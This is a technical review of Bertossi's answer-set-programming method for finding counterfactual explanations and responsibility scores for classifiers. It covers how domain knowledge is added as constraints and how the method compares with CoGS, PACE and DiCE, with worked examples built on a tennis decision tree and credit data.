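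The damage is limited. Bertossi wants the property because it lets him replace the "or" rule with ordinary rules, each of which makes one change unless another is made. For the first step in Table 1, one of them would be, with the label and choice conditions left out:

```
ent(1,1,1,do) ← ent(0,1,1,tr), not ent(0,0,1,do), not ent(0,1,0,do)
```

This replacement gives the same three counterfactuals in Table 1. One could write the program this way from the start and avoid "or". The simpler program above is head-cycle free even without the replacement, since no arrow leads into its choices.

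### Three ways to supply the classifier

The program needs a label for each record it processes. The label can come from a table, rules or an external program.

A table is a list of facts, such as `cls(0,1,1,1)` for the first row of Table 1. It works for any classifier, but requires the label of every record beforehand.

Rules require knowledge of how the classifier works. In the tennis tree, each branch that ends in "yes" becomes one rule, and a final rule gives label 0 to everything else:

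```
cls(sunny, normal, Z, 1) ← dom3(Z)
cls(overcast, Y, Z, 1) ← dom2(Y), dom3(Z)
cls(rain, Y, weak, 1) ← dom2(Y)
cls(X, Y, Z, 0) ← not cls(X, Y, Z, 1), dom1(X), dom2(Y), dom3(Z)
```

The classifier and the search for explanations are then in one program, and a user can inspect or change both.

Bertossi and Reyes's naive-Bayes classifier takes more work because it multiplies probabilities and DLV computes with whole numbers. They estimate the probabilities from 14 past days and enter them as percentages, so 9/14 becomes 64. The program multiplies them one after another, dividing by ten and dropping the remainder each time. For (rain, high, normal, weak), it gets 20,665 for "yes" and 4,608 for "no", a ratio of about 4.5, compared with 4.6 using exact fractions. The rounding changes none of the 36 labels, but a classifier with many features or close decisions would need more care.

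The third way is to call an outside program, and this is what makes the method usable with a black-box classifier. Bertossi replaces the four tennis rules with one:

```
cls(X, Y, Z, L) ← dom1(X), dom2(Y), dom3(Z), &classifier(X, Y, Z; L)
```

The `&` marks a call to a Python function that takes the three values and returns the label L. Bertossi ran the program on a version of DLV2, a newer solver, and got the expected smallest counterfactual, (sunny, high, weak).

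### The number of records

As written, the rule with the Python call covers every combination of feature values, whether or not the search needs it. The tennis example has 12 combinations, and 20 binary features would have 1,048,576. The credit data in the last section had 23 features, which would give more than eight million combinations even with only two bands each.

Bertossi calls the specification "in some sense *ideal*" because it considers all combinations, and says that this may be impractical. He suggests limiting the size of the contingency sets. The program still finds the smallest counterfactuals if they fall within the limit. He also suggests searching only the records in a data sample, which may already be labeled.

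Using a sample makes the search manageable and avoids bizarre combinations of feature values. But real data seldom contain close neighbours of a given applicant, so the smallest counterfactual in the sample may differ from the applicant much more than necessary.

For some opaque models there is another possibility. Some of the translations of random forests and neural networks mentioned in the first section produce Boolean circuits, which compute a label through "and", "or" and "not" gates. Bertossi proposes turning such circuits into rules. A small circuit in Bertossi's 2023 article computes "(a and b) or c", and three rules are enough for it:

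```
x ← a, b
d ← x
d ← c
```

Here d means that the label is 1. If a program chooses one value per feature and passes those values through rules like these, it doesn't have to list whole records with their labels. Its size grows with the number of features and gates, but the search can still take exponential time. Bertossi proposes this approach but doesn't try it on a translated network.

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, used answer-set programming to explain classifiers trained on real data. Their program is separate from Bertossi's and answers questions of the form "why this class and not that one?" It guesses logical formulas for the explanation, checks that they imply the right classes, and uses weak constraints to prefer short ones. For a completely specified record, one version of their problem is to find the fewest changes that lead to the other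 class, which is a smallest counterfactual when there are only two classes.

Geibinger and colleagues trained decision trees on three standard datasets, Iris, Wine and Glass, and explained one randomly chosen record from each. The trees had a depth of three or four. After conversion to yes-or-no tests, the records had four, five and seven features, so the largest case had only 128 combinations. The program found explanations with one change for Iris and two changes each for Wine and Glass. They report no running times.

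The Iris result also shows why an explicit counterfactual is useful. The tree classified a flower as versicolor, and the program's output changes the petal width from at most 1.65 cm to above 1.65 cm, which makes the flower virginica. The accompanying text says instead that a petal longer than 4.75 cm would have changed the class, but according to the paper's own formulas, that change alone would have left the flower versicolor.

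## How domain knowledge restricts counterfactuals

A classifier gives a label to every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. The program from the last section can therefore return a counterfactual that is impossible or that the client could never bring about. Bertossi deals with this by adding domain knowledge to the program as rules.

### Four uses of knowledge

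Some records are impossible. In a region where it never rains with a strong wind, one hard constraint in the tennis program is enough:

```
← ent(rain, Y, strong, tr)
```

Every record that the search reaches gets the mark `tr`, so the constraint applies to all of them.

Other records are possible, but not for the person who is asking. A loan applicant can't get younger, so Bertossi adds a constraint that compares the applicant's new age with the original one:

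```
← ent(Age, Z, o), ent(NewAge, NewZ, tr), NewAge < Age
```

A counterfactual is actionable if the person could bring it about. Bertossi also gives a version without a separate constraint, where the main rule, P3, requires the new age to be higher. But all the alternatives in P3 share one body, so if the applicant is already in the top age band, no new age meets the condition and the rule cannot change any feature.

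Actionability matters for advice, but requiring it can exclude useful explanations. In another of Bertossi's examples, a moving company's classifier rejects Mary, who is 28, and accepts the same record with the gender changed to male. Mary can't act on this, but she would surely want to know it. A constraint that kept gender fixed would exclude this counterfactual and reduce the x-Resp of her gender to 0. Bertossi suggests giving the actionable final records an extra mark instead, so that the program still returns the others.

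Domain knowledge can also add changes to a counterfactual. Bertossi and Reyes imagine a region where high temperature always comes with normal humidity, and medium or low temperature always comes with high humidity. They remove humidity from the alternatives in P3 and add rules that set it according to the temperature.

Finally, weak constraints can express preferences. Bertossi mentions this without giving an example, but one might be that John prefers not to move house. If the only weak constraint is against changing his address, the solver returns a counterfactual with a new address only when every counterfactual has one.

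### What the rain constraint removes

The tennis tree gives "yes" to (sunny, normal, weak) and "no" to four records.

| Record labelled "no" | Features changed | Set-minimal? | Possible if rain excludes strong wind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (sunny, high, weak) | humidity | Yes | Yes |
| (rain, normal, strong) | outlook, wind | Yes | No |
| (sunny, high, strong) | humidity, wind | No | Yes |
| (rain, high, strong) | all three | No | No |

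The two records Bertossi printed are the set-minimal ones. When he added the rain constraint, his output contained only (sunny, high, weak), again without (sunny, high, strong).

The constraint also changes the scores. The values "sunny" and "weak" each had an x-Resp of 1/2 because of (rain, normal, strong), and without that record both drop to 0. A constraint can also raise scores. In the earlier example, the record is (0, 0, 0) and only (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have label 0. If (0, 1, 0) is impossible, (1, 1, 1) becomes set-minimal, and the scores of features 1 and 3 rise from 0 to 1/3.

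Unlike a hard constraint, a weak constraint expresses a preference that the solver can violate when no counterfactual satisfies it. With a single weak constraint against changing humidity, the solver keeps (rain, normal, strong), the only counterfactual that leaves humidity unchanged. If the rain constraint is added, the solver keeps the two sunny records, although both violate the preference. A hard constraint against changing humidity, combined with the rain constraint, would have left no counterfactuals.

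### Constraints on intermediate records

Bertossi's constraint applies to records in transition, so it has to hold at every step. This causes no problem in the tennis tree because both forbidden records have the label "no", and the search would stop there anyway.

Bertossi and Reyes's example starts from (rain, high, normal, weak), where the second feature is temperature. They propose a constraint that high temperature never occurs with a strong wind. Only two of the ten counterfactuals they found violate it, but under the program's rules the constraint removes six. The four removed wrongly combine a strong wind with medium or low temperature, as in (rain, medium, high, strong). Because of the block described in the last section, every route to these four records begins by making the wind strong while the temperature is still high, and the constraint discards that step. If the constraint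 applied only to records with the mark `s`, it would remove only the two that violate it.

Suppose two binary features must always be equal, and the record is (0, 0). The record (1, 1) also satisfies this rule, but the program changes one feature at a time, so it would have to pass through (1, 0) or (0, 1). A constraint on records in transition forbids both, so the program cannot reach (1, 1).

Constraining only the final record helps if (1, 0) or (0, 1) has label 1. If both have label 0, the search stops at an impossible record and never reaches (1, 1). The simpler program from the last section, which chooses a complete record at once, has neither problem. It needs one extra line:

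```
← new1(X), new2(Y), X ≠ Y
```

One-hot encoding raises the same difficulty in practice. Many classifiers take a number as a row of bits, one for each range of values, with exactly one bit set. Bertossi's example is the external risk estimate from the credit data, which is split into five ranges at 64, 71, 76 and 81. An estimate of 65 falls in the second range, so it becomes 0 1 0 0 0 (the paper prints a sixth bit).

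Raising the estimate to 78 requires changing two bits. Setting the new bit first gives 0 1 0 1 0, and clearing the old one first gives 0 0 0 0 0. Requiring every record in transition to have exactly one bit set would rule out both, so the estimate could never change. Bertossi's printed constraint only forbids having two bits set, so the program can still clear the old bit first. It then needs another constraint to keep the search from ending at five zeros.

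Even with that repair, a single change of range uses up both of the changes that the program can make to binary features. The weak constraints also count it as two changes, so a risk estimate that could change the label by itself would get an x-Resp of 1/2 instead of 1.

It is easier to keep the range as one feature with five values and convert it to bits when calling the classifier. Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *PACE*. Their answer-set program uses the original values to build whole candidate records, which a neural network then classifies.

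### Changing the probabilities instead

Bertossi also proposes adding domain knowledge to Resp by conditioning its underlying probability distribution on a constraint, such as a rule that nobody under 20 has an overdraft above $50,000. Records that violate the constraint get probability 0, and the probabilities of the others increase proportionally to add up to 1.

The table shows the effect on (sunny, normal, weak), assuming that all 12 tennis records are equally likely at first and that the original value is included among the possible values.

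| Original value | Resp, no constraint | Resp, no rain with strong wind | Resp, no overcast with strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |
| normal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| weak | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Without a constraint, the wind matters only after the outlook changes to rain. A weak wind then gives "yes" and a strong wind gives "no", so the average label is 1/2 and the score is (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. If a constraint rules out rain with a strong wind, the average label is 1 and the score is 0.

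Replacing "sunny" changes the label only when the wind is strong and the new value is rain. A constraint that rules out overcast raises the probability of rain from 1/3 to 1/2, so the score in the last column rises from 1/6 to 1/4. The x-Resp of "sunny" is 1/2 with or without the constraint.

Conditioning can also give a different result from a constraint on interventions. Suppose that, for the two features that must be equal, only (1, 1) has label 0. With the constraint on records in transition, the program finds no counterfactual. Conditioning leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the only possible records, so once feature 2 changes to 1 as a contingency, feature 1 must also be 1. The label is then certain to be 0, and feature 1 gets a Resp of 1/2.

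The average is undefined if the contingent changes already produce an impossible combination, such as rain with a strong wind when humidity is the feature being scored. Bertossi doesn't discuss this case. He leaves the comparison of the two approaches to future experiments.

### Querying the counterfactuals

A user who doesn't know in advance what to exclude can query the program instead. Bertossi and Reyes ask whether the search ever produced a sunny day with a strong wind, and what label it had. Their brave query returns five records, three labeled "no" and two labeled "yes". The two labeled "yes" are not counterfactuals, so a list of final records would not have included them.

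Another query searches for counterfactuals that leave the wind unchanged. It returns four records under the brave semantics but none under the cautious semantics. Bertossi and Reyes conclude from the empty cautious result that at least one counterfactual changes the wind.

The conclusion is true, but the empty answer doesn't establish it. The brave output consists of whole records, and a cautious answer would have to be the same record in every model. The ten counterfactuals are all different, so the answer would be empty even if none of them changed the wind. A brave query for `expl(wind, weak)` would show whether any counterfactual changes the wind, because P6 produces that statement exactly when one does. The cautious version would show whether they all do.

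### Causal links between features

The rules that make humidity follow temperature contain two mistakes as Bertossi and Reyes print them. The head has a variable for temperature that the body never gives a value. The new record also gets the mark `tr`, while the stopping rule P4 looks for `do`, so the search doesn't stop if the change in humidity is what turns the label to "no". In a program that chooses complete records, three rules do the job:

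```
newHumidity(normal) ← newTemperature(high)
newHumidity(high) ← newTemperature(medium)
newHumidity(high) ← newTemperature(low)
```

Seven of the 11 records with label "no" then remain possible. If consequences count as changes, as in Bertossi's weak constraints, (sunny, high, normal, strong) has the fewest changes, with two. If only direct changes count, four more records tie with it, because a humidity change that follows from a temperature change is not counted.

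The CoGS system is built around this distinction between direct changes and their consequences. Dasgupta (2025), in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, illustrates it with a loan applicant, also called John, whose credit score of 599 is too low. John can't raise his score directly. CoGS's solution is for him to pay off his debt, which raises his score to 620. CoGS outputs a sequence of steps, whereas the order of changes in Bertossi's program has no meaning outside the search.

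Users can supply the causal links themselves or use a rule-learning algorithm, FOLD-SE, to find them in data. *CoGS* (Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, 2025) calls for a person to verify the learned links, since the algorithm can mistake a correlation for a cause.

Dasgupta reports results for three public datasets. The counts are for sets of counterfactuals, because a number may vary within a range.

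| Dataset | Features used | Sets of counterfactuals | Time for one example path |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 7 | 240 | 3.2 seconds |
| Adult income | 6 | 112 | 1.1 seconds |
| Car evaluation | 4 | 78 | 1.2 seconds |

In the income example, a 28-year-old man changes from "unmarried" to "husband", and his marital status changes to match. His capital gain also rises from $6,000 to over $6,849, although the path lists no action for this. The causal rule keeps the two marriage features consistent, but getting married still isn't a sensible way to earn more.

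These are small problems, and Dasgupta names high computation time as a limitation. Dasgupta and colleagues found that the time grew with the number of values per categorical feature. On the car data, it rose from 1.3 to 15.5 seconds when the average number of values increased from two to three. On the German data, it rose from 9 to 28 seconds when the average increased from 2.2 to 2.6.

Dasgupta criticizes Bertossi for using minimal counterfactuals to compute scores without building in the causal dependencies among features. Dasgupta cites only the 2020 conference paper and so overlooks the humidity rules of 2021. The criticism is still mostly fair, because those rules are a three-line sketch that doesn't work as printed. CoGS also handles intermediate records better. If a step leads to a state that violates a causal rule, CoGS takes further actions until the state is consistent again, then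 drops the inconsistent states from the path.

Bertossi's program has an advantage with black-box classifiers, however, because it calls the classifier directly. CoGS uses FOLD-SE to learn rules that imitate the classifier, then searches those rules. For a neural network on the German data, the rules agreed with the network only 81.5% of the time, so a path may end at a record that the network still rejects.

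### Is this easier than changing code?

Bertossi says that a purely procedural approach to such constraints would be much more complex and would require changing the underlying code, and Bertossi and Reyes say the same. Neither paper compares the answer-set program with a procedural one. The claim is hard to believe for the rain constraint, because a loop over the 12 tennis records needs only one "if" statement to skip the rainy ones with a strong wind.

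The claim is more plausible for methods that find counterfactuals by numerical optimisation or with a trained network. *Model-Based Counterfactual Synthesizer for Interpretation* (2021) shows that the popular optimisation method DiCE suggested more education without any increase in age. The paper fixes this by building the causal link into the architecture of a network that generates counterfactuals, which takes much more work than adding a rule. Mixed-integer optimisation is another declarative alternative to answer-set programming, with a different kind of solver. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) uses it and states causal constraints as implications.

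Iakovets and colleagues came closest to a test. They explained a neural network's predictions of whether people earn more than $50,000. Age and sex had to stay fixed, and education, occupation and working hours could change only in small steps. Their program found a permitted counterfactual for 24% of 1,000 people. DiCE found a counterfactual for 74%, but only 4% of its suggestions obeyed the constraints.

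A random search given the same set of permitted records did exactly as well as the answer-set program on 200 people, finding counterfactuals for 29.5% of them, and was slightly faster. So most of the benefit came from stating the constraints, which ordinary code could also use. Exhaustive search, which stood in for the program in a further test, did better than random search only when there were more records to try. With about 700 permitted records per person, it succeeded for 77% of people, against 67% for a random search limited to 80 attempts.

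An advantage of explicit rules is that people can check them. The listing in *PACE* allows education to move in both directions, so the program may propose changing a bachelor's degree to an associate degree. A reader can spot this and delete the line. Mistakes about how the rules interact are harder to see. The temperature constraint is a single line that looks correct, and a reader has to trace the search to discover that it removes four legitimate counterfactuals.

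### Knowledge that the method cannot yet use

In *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*, Bertossi (2023) lists kinds of knowledge that explanation scores should take into account. Some concern a single record, for example that nobody under six has a PhD, or that a person with no occupation has no income. The program can already express these constraints.

Some constraints relate different records, such as a rule that any two people with the same postcode live in the same city. Whether a changed record is possible then depends on other people's records, but Bertossi's program contains only the applicant's.

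Domain knowledge may also be statistical. Two features may be independent, a probability may have an upper limit, or a Bayesian network may describe how the features depend on each other. None of this makes any particular record impossible, so a hard constraint can't express it. It has to enter through the probability distribution, where it affects both Resp and Shap. Bertossi says it is an open challenge to build all these kinds of knowledge into the definition and computation of scores.
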